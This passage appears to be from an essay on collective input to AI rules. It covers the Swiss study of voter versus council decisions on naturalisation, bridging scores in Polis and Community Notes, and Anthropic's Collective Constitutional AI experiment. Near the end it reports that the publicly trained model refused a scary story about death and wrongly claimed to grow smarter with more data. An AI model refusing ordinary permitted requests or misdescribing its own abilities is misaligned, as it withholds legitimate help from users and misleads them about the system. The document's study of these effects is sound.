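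His evidence that legislatures can be trusted comes partly from Britain, where Parliament in the 1960s liberalised abortion law, legalised sex between consenting men and abolished the death penalty for murder without a court forcing it to. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

One answer to Waldron is that a second check is worth having if wrongly denying a right is worse than wrongly granting one. Criminal trials apply the same reasoning when they let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. This argument works when only one side has a right at stake. In the labour cases, employers claimed freedom of contract while workers wanted protection from dangerous conditions, so the second check helped one side and harmed the other.

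Waldron limits his argument to societies where elections work reasonably well and most people take each other's rights seriously. His argument also relies on justifying a decision to the citizens who lost on the grounds that they had an equal say. This justification doesn't apply to foreign residents, because they have no vote.

### When Swiss voters chose new citizens

Switzerland provides unusually good evidence about people in this position. After at least 12 years in the country, immigrants could apply for citizenship to the municipality where they lived. In the early 1990s, citizens voted on each applicant in about 79% of municipalities, usually by a show of hands at an assembly and sometimes by secret ballot. In about 20%, the elected council decided. Hainmueller and Hangartner measured the effect of this difference in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*

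They could do so because the courts forced a change. In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever turned them down had to give reasons, which voters in a secret ballot don't do. Assemblies tried to comply by treating objections raised at the meeting as the reasons for rejection, but the court ruled in 2004 that this could only be a temporary solution. Several cantons (Swiss states) then rewrote their laws, and about 600 municipalities in the study had to hand the decision to their councils.

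Hainmueller and Hangartner surveyed municipalities about their procedures and used data from about 1,400 of them for 1991 to 2009. For each year they divided the number of ordinary naturalisations by the number of eligible foreign residents. In simplified form, their model is:

naturalisation rate = municipality effect + year effect + d × V + error

V is 1 if voters decide and 0 if the council does. The municipality effect captures lasting differences between places, such as a conservative local culture, and the year effect captures changes across the whole country. The effect of letting voters decide is d. Suppose a municipality's rate rises from 2% to 3.5% when its council takes over, while rates elsewhere rise by 0.3 percentage points. The estimated effect of the switch is 1.2 percentage points.

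Switching away from popular votes raised the naturalization rate by an estimated 1.22 percentage points. That is about 60% above the 2% average under popular votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 79%. The effect grew over time, reaching an estimated increase of up to 115–130% in the three years after the switch. Hainmueller and Hangartner calculate that about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens in the switching municipalities over the last five years without the change.

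Most municipalities had no choice about whether or when to switch, so a growing welcome for immigrants is unlikely to explain why they did. Their naturalisation rates also showed no unusual trend in the five years beforehand. Better applicants can't explain the jump either. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people whose cases came up just after the switch had applied before anyone knew about it.

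As a further check, Hainmueller and Hangartner looked at foreigners who had been married to a Swiss citizen for at least five years. A federal office decides these cases, so a change in local procedure should not affect them, and the study found no effect. Together, these checks make it very likely that the switch caused the rise.

### Why giving reasons may matter

It seems unlikely that naturalisation rates rose simply because council members knew more about the applicants. Voters in secret ballots had received leaflets describing each applicant, and assemblies often interviewed them in person. The switch also raised rates by 80% in places that had used secret ballots and by 72% in those that had used assemblies, so meeting the applicants and discussing them in public doesn't seem to have protected them much.

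Hainmueller and Hangartner think the main cause was legal accountability. Swiss law allows a municipality to reject an applicant for poor language skills but not for their origin or religion. Voters could ignore this rule without consequences. Councillors had to state their reasons publicly, and a rejected applicant could ask a court to review them.

Several findings fit this explanation. In an earlier study of secret-ballot votes, the same researchers found that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe, while language skills made almost no difference. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained the most from the switch to councils. The switch had a large effect where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong and almost none where it was weak. Of 37 municipal officials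 who discussed the causes in interviews, 25 said the duty to justify a rejection played a major role.

The evidence from appeals is weaker. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, naturalisation rates were about 40% higher in the year after a council lost a relatively large number of appeals. Hainmueller and Hangartner found no such effect where citizens voted, and concluded that voters didn't react to the courts. But their estimate for voters covers only 35 municipalities, and its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for councils.

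The switch also changed both who decided and whether they had to give reasons. Councillors may have been more tolerant than voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner had no direct measure of councillors' views, although the Swiss People's Party tended to hold more council seats where it won more votes. A difference in tolerance also wouldn't easily explain why the effect was largest in the most hostile places. A study that separated the two changes more cleanly would need councils that didn't have to give reasons, or voters who had to give them.

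The study compares two kinds of majority vote, neither of which required support from opposed groups, so it doesn't test bridging. The applicants had no vote, so software like Polis couldn't have identified them as an opinion group.

The Swiss result also concerns decisions about individuals, while an AI constitution consists of general rules. Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that voters would treat whole groups more harshly, since people tend to judge individuals more kindly than the groups they belong to, but they say that only studies elsewhere could settle this. Waldron draws a related distinction. He thinks people in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on whom to throw overboard, although they could fairly vote on a rule for choosing. He also leaves court review of officials' decisions out of his argument, so the Swiss result is compatible with his view that legislatures should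 have the last word on legislation.

### When elected bodies and courts do the harm

Hainmueller and Hangartner quote the economist John Matsusaka's warning against assuming that legislatures treat minorities better than voters do. Southern legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws, which segregated Black Americans, and elected representatives interned Japanese American citizens during the Second World War. Matsusaka concluded in 2005 that there was no convincing evidence that direct democracy harms minorities more often. The Swiss study now provides such evidence for one country and one kind of decision.

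Courts failed these groups too. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld segregation, and in 1944 it upheld a criminal conviction for defying the removal of Japanese Americans. In his *Skrmetti* opinion, Thomas recalls that the Court upheld Virginia's forced sterilisation law in 1927. The guarantee of equal protection had been in the Constitution since 1868, so an entrenched right can exist for decades without helping the people who most need it. But the Court turned against segregation in 1954, and Waldron acknowledges this as a service to the country.

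The South under Jim Crow also falls outside Waldron's argument, because southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. It is the clearest example of what worried Ely. The southern legislatures were elected, as the Swiss councils were, but for decades courts let them discriminate, so electing the people who decide is not enough to protect a minority.

### What an AI exercise has instead

Developers set some rules that users can't change. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, contains hard constraints, including a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. A public exercise that advises the company can't remove them. But they mostly concern catastrophic harm rather than the treatment of minorities, and the company can rewrite them whenever it likes, so they don't limit the developer the way an entrenched right limits the people in power.

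In the United States, the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and equal voting rights restrict governments, so they offer little help against a private company. Ordinary anti-discrimination law does apply to private companies. The Supreme Court has held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender breaks federal employment law, and a company that used a model to do the same would have no obvious excuse. But a legislature can repeal such a law by ordinary majority, and the law covers particular decisions, such as hiring, rather than most of what a chatbot says. A user who thinks a chatbot describes her religion unfairly would usually have no legal case.

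The exercises normally lack every step that makes a right work. Participants might approve the principle "The AI should answer in the national language" without any speakers of a minority language taking part, and those speakers would have nowhere to bring a claim. Participants usually vote without explaining themselves, as Swiss voters did in secret ballots. OpenAI did ask its participants to explain their rankings, but an explanation gives little protection unless someone can reject it as prejudiced. Nobody outside the company can overrule its reviewers.

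Organisers could add some of these steps without a court. They could let any affected group, including people who hadn't taken part, object to a principle before training begins. The organisers would then have to justify the principle in writing, and an independent panel could send it back if the reasons were poor. The Swiss study offers some support for this design, but a court could review the Swiss councils' decisions, and a panel that the developer paid and could ignore would be a much weaker check.

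## Bridging: scoring agreement across opposed groups

In a population of 1,000, a group of 200 loses most votes that set it against the other 800, unless it has votes to trade or a right to enforce. Bridging gives the group another kind of protection, because a statement scores higher when people who usually disagree both support it. To score well, a statement needs support among both the 200 and the 800.

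The best-known bridging score comes from Polis, an open-source web program from 2012. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the program turns individual votes into a score.

### From statements to a table of votes

The organiser of a Polis exercise writes a prompt, such as "How should chatbots handle politics?", and a few initial statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The organiser can reject new statements that are abusive or off topic.

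Most participants see only some of the statements. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis exercises in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The median exercise had 332 participants, 128 statements and about 33 votes per participant. In exercises that kept admitting new statements, the typical participant voted on about 15% of the statements available.

The software picks each person's next statement at random, but gives more weight to statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people have agreed with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. A statement that draws early disagreement may therefore never get enough votes to show how the groups feel about it. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

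Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, Polis fills in the statement's average vote, which would be 0.2 if 60% of voters agreed and 40% disagreed. Polis generally leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

### From the table to opinion groups

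With 100 statements, each participant's votes are a list of 100 numbers, which is too many to plot. The software uses a standard technique called principal component analysis to reduce each participant's list to two numbers. The technique finds the two directions along which participants differ most and uses them as the axes of a map, where people who voted alike are close together.

People who cast few votes would bunch in the middle of this map, because averages stand in for most of their votes. The software corrects for this by moving them outwards. If someone voted on 25 of 100 statements, it multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of 100/25, which is 2.

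The software then sorts the people on the map into groups. It places a few centres, assigns each person to the nearest one and moves each centre to the middle of the people assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries this with two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

In 2015 a public consultation in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. After filtering, the data covered 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but people in both agreed that taxi services could improve and that Uber drivers should carry liability insurance for passengers. A survey with fixed questions about whether to allow Uber could easily have missed this agreement.

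However, the map leaves out a lot of the variation in people's votes. In the Uber exercise, its first direction captured 22% of that variation and its second 6%, so about 72% played no part in forming the groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis isn't designed for yes-or-no data, and that this way of grouping can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

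### Group-aware consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a given statement:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The group-aware consensus, or GAC, is the product of these estimates:

GAC = estimate for group 1 × estimate for group 2 × … × estimate for the last group

Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only two members of a group have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 75% instead of 100%. If nobody has voted, it is 50%. The correction hardly matters when there are many votes. For example, 720 agreements out of 800 votes give 721/802, or 89.9%, instead of 90%.

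Suppose a group of 800 and a group of 200 vote on two statements, and everyone votes on both.

| | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Overall support | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement S | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement T | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

S has more supporters, but T has the higher GAC because each group contributes one number to the product, whatever its size. One more supporter in the small group would raise S's GAC by about 0.0045, while one more in the large group would raise it by only 0.00025, an eighteenth as much. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the organisation behind Polis, explains that even a small group can keep a score low if it is united. If all 800 members of the large group supported a statement and all 200 members of the small group opposed it, the statement would have 80% support and a GAC of about 0.005.

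GAC therefore departs from the anonymity condition in May's theorem, under which two people can swap votes without changing the result. If a supporter of S in the large group swaps votes on S with an opponent in the small one, S's overall support stays at 76% but its GAC rises. People's names still don't affect the score, because two people who swapped all their votes would also swap groups, leaving GAC unchanged.

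The correction for sparse votes can also produce odd rankings. Polis assumes that people agree with the statements they write, so a new statement starts with an estimate of 2/3 in the author's group and 1/2 in the other. This gives it a GAC of 0.33, which is higher than S's, before anyone else has read it. If two more people in each group then agree and nobody disagrees, its GAC rises to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is higher than T's, even though T has 700 supporters. An organiser who selects statements by GAC should therefore require a minimum number of votes in each group.

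### The lowest approval rate in any group

A simpler bridging score is the lowest approval rate among the groups, which is 20% for S and 70% for T. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) applied this score to four Polis datasets with two groups each and found that it closely tracked the product of the two groups' approval rates.

The two scores can still rank statements differently. Suppose everyone in the large group and half of the small group support a third statement, U. Its product is 0.50, slightly above T's 0.49, because the large group's unanimous support makes up for the small group's lower support. But its lowest approval rate is 50%, well below T's 70%. An organiser who wants to know how the least satisfied group feels should use the lowest rate.

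Neither score counts shared opposition as agreement. If 90% of each group rejects a statement, the product of their approval rates is 0.01 and the lowest approval rate is 10%. Dong and colleagues mention an alternative that adds the product of the two rejection rates, which would give this statement a score of 0.82. The usual scores reflect this agreement only if someone submits the opposite statement.

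The organiser can also define the groups in advance instead of letting software find them. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, did this with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. They wanted each side to have equal influence even if one had more participants. The final joint statements had at least 84% support on every side. This is impressive during a war, but peacebuilders agree with each other far more than their societies do.

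A high lowest rate becomes harder to reach as the organiser adds groups. Konya and colleagues also divided participants by characteristics such as age, gender and religiosity. Because nobody could vote on every statement, the software predicted many of the votes. One wrong prediction about a small subgroup could therefore cause a statement to fail even if Israelis and Palestinians both supported it. For this reason, the organisers also accepted statements that did well on a different score, based on the one X uses for Community Notes.

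Another option is to give extra weight to the groups that like a statement least, while still counting the others. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which used the lowest rate to develop AI policies, sets out a formula with two settings. One controls how much extra weight those groups get, and at its extreme only the least favourable group counts. The other controls how much a group's size matters. If weight grows with the square root of size, a group of 800 counts twice as much as a group of 200. It would count four times as much if weight were proportional to size, and the same if size were ignored.

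Ranking statements by their lowest approval rate in any group can also favour statements that hardly anyone likes. In an example from *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), two groups have six members each, and the three highest-scoring comments all have the same two supporters, one from each group. Each scores 1/6, while comments that most of one group supports but nobody in the other does score 0.

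### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's system doesn't sort people into groups. It gives each rater and each note a position on a single line of viewpoints, which it learns from the ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula:

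predicted rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level reflects how often people rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for people who rate all notes generously. The viewpoint match is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other three terms. The software chooses the values that best predict the actual ratings, and X shows a note publicly if its note term reaches about 0.40.

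One-sided support doesn't raise the note term. Suppose the general level is 0.5, every rater term is 0 and raters hold one of two viewpoints, +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call a note helpful (1) and ten at −1 call it unhelpful (0). If the note's viewpoint is 0.5 and its note term is 0, the model predicts 0.5 + (0.5 × 1) = 1 for the first group and 0.5 + (0.5 × −1) = 0 for the second. Both predictions match the ratings, so raising the note term would not improve the fit, even with another thousand supporters at +1.

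If both sides rate the note helpful, the note's viewpoint can't explain the ratings, because any viewpoint value that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. The model has to raise the note term to nearly 0.5 instead, and X shows the note.

| Who rates the note | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at +1 say helpful, 10 at −1 say unhelpful | 0.9 | about 0.5 | about 0 |
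| 50 at +1 and 50 at −1 all say helpful | 1 | 0 | nearly 0.5 |
| 100 at +1 say helpful, nobody at −1 rates it | 1 | about 0.42 | about 0.08 |

In the last row, a high note term or a strong viewpoint would explain the ratings equally well. The software chooses between them by penalising large numbers, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on note terms five times as heavy as that on viewpoints. The viewpoint therefore accounts for five-sixths of the support, and the note stays hidden until people on the other side rate it.

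X has since added other checks. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note now also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side, partly because coordinated accounts can fake agreement between the sides.

### Does bridging pick better notes?

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with a supermajority rule that selected notes if at least 84% of raters found them helpful. They showed 7,387 Twitter users misleading posts, some with notes and some without. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the supermajority notes, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful.

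The true advantage is probably smaller. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winning algorithm's result may partly reflect chance. In a second survey, the effect of bridging notes was 26%, though part of the drop may be because that survey included some notes that scored too low for public display. Evidence in a note can persuade both sides that a claim is false, but it is harder to persuade both sides with evidence in a dispute about whether a chatbot should discuss abortion.

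The model also depends on placing people along the right line of viewpoints. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found that people disagree along at least two lines. The first is left against right, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle.

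Adding a second line wouldn't by itself get more of these notes published, because their note terms were just as low in the two-line model. But it would show that many of them appeal strongly to one end of the second divide. In the one-line model, they appear only to have weak general appeal.

### One threshold, different standards

An organiser who selects statements by GAC has to choose a minimum score. The same minimum requires more agreement within each group when there are more groups, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

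| Number of groups | GAC if 90% of every group agrees | Support needed in every group for a GAC of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87% |

A statement with 90% support in every group would pass a threshold of 0.6 if the software found two groups, but fail if the software found five. Organisers could fix this part of the problem by taking the square root of the score with two groups, the cube root with three, and so on. The statement would then score 0.9 regardless of the number of groups.

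The number of groups is uncertain. Gelauff found that Polis reported two groups in 85 of 114 exercises, three in 20, four in six and five in three. He was able to recalculate the groups from the final votes in 112 exercises, and the number changed in 42 of them, usually upward. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff claims only that his numbers are different, not that they are more accurate.

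These differences can change which statements pass. Suppose the software splits the group of 800 into two groups of 400, and statement T has 100% support in one and 40% in the other. Nobody has changed their vote, but T's GAC falls from 0.49 to 0.28 and its lowest approval rate from 70% to 40%. The cube root of the new GAC is 0.65, which is still below 0.70, the square root of the original. Splitting a group can never raise the lowest rate, and apart from small effects of the correction for sparse votes, it can't raise the GAC either.

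Polis also always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they agree about almost everything. In that case, a high GAC shows little more than a high average would. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group has no separate factor in the product, so its opposition barely affects the score.

### Votes without intensity

A Polis vote records whether someone agrees, but not how much they care. Small and colleagues suggested letting participants mark a statement as important to them, but left this to future work.

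GAC can still protect an intense minority if its members vote alike. Under the bill for chatbots in the national language only, 90 people each gain 1 and ten speakers of a minority language each lose 20. The bill passes by majority vote. But if Polis puts the ten in their own group and they all disagree, the GAC is 91/92 × 1/12, or about 0.08, so the bill would almost certainly fail.

However, the score would also be 0.08 if the 90 each gained 20 and the ten each lost 0.1. Under GAC, a mildly annoyed minority could then block something that matters a great deal to everyone else. Storable votes and quadratic voting handle this better because people who use more votes on one issue have fewer left for the others, whereas Polis participants can disagree with a statement without giving up any influence over the rest.

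Participants also vote without knowing what will happen if a statement fails. A legislator who dislikes a compromise may still vote for it because the default outcome is worse. Someone who wants chatbots to argue for a side on request might accept "The AI should explain the best case for each side" if the alternative were a ban on political topics. But if nobody tells them about that alternative, they may click "disagree".

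### Why no package can form

Polis scores each statement on its own, and Small and colleagues say the method assumes no relationships between statements. Participants therefore cannot accept one statement in return for another, as legislators can when they trade votes.

In the earlier logrolling example, A wanted chatbots in a minority language, B wanted chatbots that worked well for blind users, and C opposed both. Suppose A, B and C are opinion groups, and 90% of each group agrees with a statement that benefits it, while 10% agrees with one that doesn't. Only one of the three groups supports each proposal, so each has a GAC of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. In a legislature, A and B could trade votes and pass both proposals.

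Combining both proposals into one statement wouldn't help much. A and B would now agree, but C would still object, so the GAC would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08. This low score protects C when it would lose 6 on each proposal and the trade would do more harm than good, but it also blocks the trade when C would lose only 1 on each and the total gain would be 6.

The more serious failure is that bridging can miss a deal that benefits everyone. For example, a third proposal might be worth +5 to C and −1 to each of A and B. If all three pass, each group gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. Scored separately, each proposal still gets 0.009 and fails. A single statement containing all three would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is above T.

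Polis participants are unlikely to write that statement, because they are asked to put only one idea in each statement and are limited to 140 characters. They also can't negotiate with the other groups, and the votes don't show how much each group cares about each proposal, which someone would need to know to design the deal.

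## An AI constitution chosen by a bridging score

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot and then trained a model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that they believe the model was the first to be fine-tuned on principles collected from the public in this way.

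A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers couldn't balance the sample by race using the company's records. Participants read the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and voted on short statements. They had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, although dividing the total by the 1,002 participants gives 38. With either average, a typical participant voted on roughly an eighth of the remaining statements, and each statement received at most about 140 votes on average. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups.

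### Where the cut-off came from

The organisers ranked the statements by GAC, the product of the estimated agreement in each group. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The organisers based the cutoff on the constitution Anthropic's staff had already written for Claude, in which the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas. They split the public's statements into separate ideas too, and accepted statements from the top of the list until they had 95 ideas.

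This put the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723. The square root of 0.723 is 0.85, so a statement qualified if about 85% of each group agreed with it. A statement could also qualify with uneven support, such as 95% of one group and about 76% of the other. Because the median score was below the cut-off, fewer than half of the statements qualified.

Huang and colleagues chose the number 95 to keep the two constitutions comparable, and because they weren't sure their training method would work on a text of a very different length. The number doesn't reflect a judgment about how much agreement is enough. If Anthropic's staff had written a document with 50 ideas, the public's statements would have needed a higher score to be included. Huang and colleagues accept that there was no "true" reference point. They also considered keeping every statement and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training,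 which would have given low-scoring statements a little influence instead of none.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the procedure for offering no formal guarantees. It recommends treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election in which the candidates are values. The organisers judged each statement separately, so nothing ensured that the selected statements together represented all voters.

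After merging similar statements, the organisers had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution.

### What missed the cut

Some statements failed because few people liked them. Huang and colleagues list "AI should be an ordained minister", "AI should have emotion", "AI should not give advice" and a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

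Two others failed because the opinion groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution includes a principle that encourages the common good and another that respects human autonomy, but it doesn't rank them.

Huang and colleagues present this pair as examples of conflicting public statements, but the organisers wrote both. They were among 21 seed statements that showed participants what a suitable contribution looked like. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules.

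The organisers had labelled eight of the 21 seeds as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, which told the AI not to endorse conspiracy theories, has a recognisable counterpart among the 75 principles. Besides the opposed pair, the missing seeds said that the AI should:

- protect free speech, even when the content might be offensive
- support democracy
- respect non-Western perspectives
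- correct historical injustices and systemic biases
- prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

Huang and colleagues don't give a score for the statement on marginalised communities or explain why it was left out. Its score was almost certainly below 0.723, since the organisers took the highest-scoring statements. One group may have rejected the statement, or both may have been lukewarm about it, and these would mean different things for those communities.

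The final text does protect minorities in other ways, through principles on discrimination, on accepting people of different races, religions and sexual orientations, and on being accessible to people with disabilities. These are mostly about the AI treating everyone equally well, whereas the missing statement was about putting some groups first.

Anthropic's own constitution contained four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public version has none, which is easier to understand because everyone who voted on it was recruited in the United States.

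### What the staff decided

The cut-off was one of many choices the organisers made. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which came out before the paper of the same title, describes these choices in unusual detail.

| Decision | What the organisers did | Reason, effect or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family | Pilots without this filter produced off-topic statements |
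| Which statements to allow | Had the Collective Intelligence Project moderate alone, using criteria set beforehand | This removed about three-quarters of the statements |
| Repeated ideas | Merged similar statements | Keeping them would have given common ideas more weight |
| Wording | Rewrote statements as instructions for choosing between two responses | A standard template could have quoted the public's words unchanged |
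| Importance | Gave no principle extra weight for mattering more to people | Some principles probably matter more to people than others |
| Conflicts between principles | Left them to the model | Huang and colleagues say that these trade-offs need much more human input |

The filter on participants was fairly strict. Huang and colleagues argue that it was unlikely to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product haven't both read about it and talked about it recently. The exercise therefore represents Americans who were following AI in 2023, and they may have trusted AI more or less than other Americans did.

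The organisers removed some substantive statements during moderation. One would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. Another said that the AI should report illegal activity, which the organisers rejected because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but removing the statement meant that participants never voted on whether an AI should inform on its users.

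Rewording could change a rule's meaning. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation." The training method compares two responses, so the rule had to be made comparative. But the new wording also introduced intent, so a response containing an honest mistake could satisfy it, even though the public's version ruled out all misinformation.

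The seeds may also have mattered more than the organisers thought. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them. However, the organisers took seven of the seeds from Anthropic's constitution, and five of these reappear almost word for word in the public one, either alone or merged with other statements. Anthropic cites one of the five, a principle about human rights and discrimination, as an example of how the public's constitution resembles its own. Participants approved that principle, so the agreement is real, but they didn't come up with it independently. Still, five principles out of 75 can't explain most of the overlap between the two documents.

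### How the two constitutions differ

That overlap was about 50% of concepts, by the organisers' count. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the two texts together. The public's version puts more emphasis on impartiality, and several of its principles are about giving balanced, objective answers that reflect all sides. It also has a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacks. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's staff wrote more about what to avoid.

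Anthropic's text includes several principles that the public's doesn't. It tells the model not to give the impression of medical expertise and to prefer responses suitable for children. It also contains a long series of principles against an AI wanting power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public's version addresses some of the same concerns with principles against controlling humans or threatening humanity.

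### What happened to the model

The organisers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Claude model of the time. They trained the Public model on the public's principles and the Standard model on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
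| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and picked the better response, with 500 comparisons per pair of models. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the Standard model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant. They also label the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so its direction is slightly uncertain.

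The clearest improvement was in bias. The organisers measured it with BBQ, a test that gives the model questions it lacks the information to answer, to see whether it relies on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, from age and race to religion and income, though Anthropic calls the difference small. The gap was largest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability, but none of the 75 principles mentions physical appearance, so something more general must have changed as well.

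Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with the answers of different groups of Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. But the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often.

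A model trained on the public's rules sounded less like the public, but participants had voted for an AI that sticks to facts rather than opinion. An AI that follows this rule will give fewer opinions of any kind. The test measures whether a model shares people's views, not whether it behaves as they want.

The Public model was more forthcoming on questions with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. The Public model also answered yes when asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, while the Standard model declined to advise.

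Two other examples reflect less well on the public's constitution. It includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", and the Public model refused to tell a scary story about death, while the Standard model told one. The constitution also favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When someone asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly answered that training had fixed its knowledge. The Public model's answer followed that principle but broke several others about telling the truth. Participants had approved each principle separately, and nobody had asked them which should take priority in a conflict.

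The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers don't show how often the models diverged in ordinary use.

### What the experiment could not measure

Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. It proposes checking a model's outputs against those guidelines, with the developer's own model as judge.

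The training may also have weakened the effect of the public's principles. A principle about disability, for example, has little effect if few of the training prompts involve disability. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the new principles. It calls this "likely a mistake" that it noticed too late.

Technical settings also had a large effect. Early versions of both models prioritized harmlessness so heavily that they answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. Participants didn't vote on that weight, although it changed the models' manner more obviously than most of the principles did.

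The experiment also can't show whether bridging made a difference. Testing that would take a third model, trained on the statements with the highest overall support. Those statements would probably have been similar to the ones chosen by bridging, because participants agreed so much. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each statement split the voters, on a scale from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. They take this as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. But the agreement may equally reflect the task, since participants were writing general rules for a chatbot and saw no examples of how it would behave.

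### What developers have done since

The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the experiment a success and expressed hope that developers would build such processes into their main models. OpenAI has done the most since then. It had already funded outside experiments through a grant programme, and it then set up a team to work public input into its products, as the trade site OODA Loop reported. It also acted as a "committed audience" for another Collective Intelligence Project exercise, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, which asked the public which risks from AI mattered most. The exercise's recommendations included creating and empowering forums for public input, and OpenAI contributed a written response.

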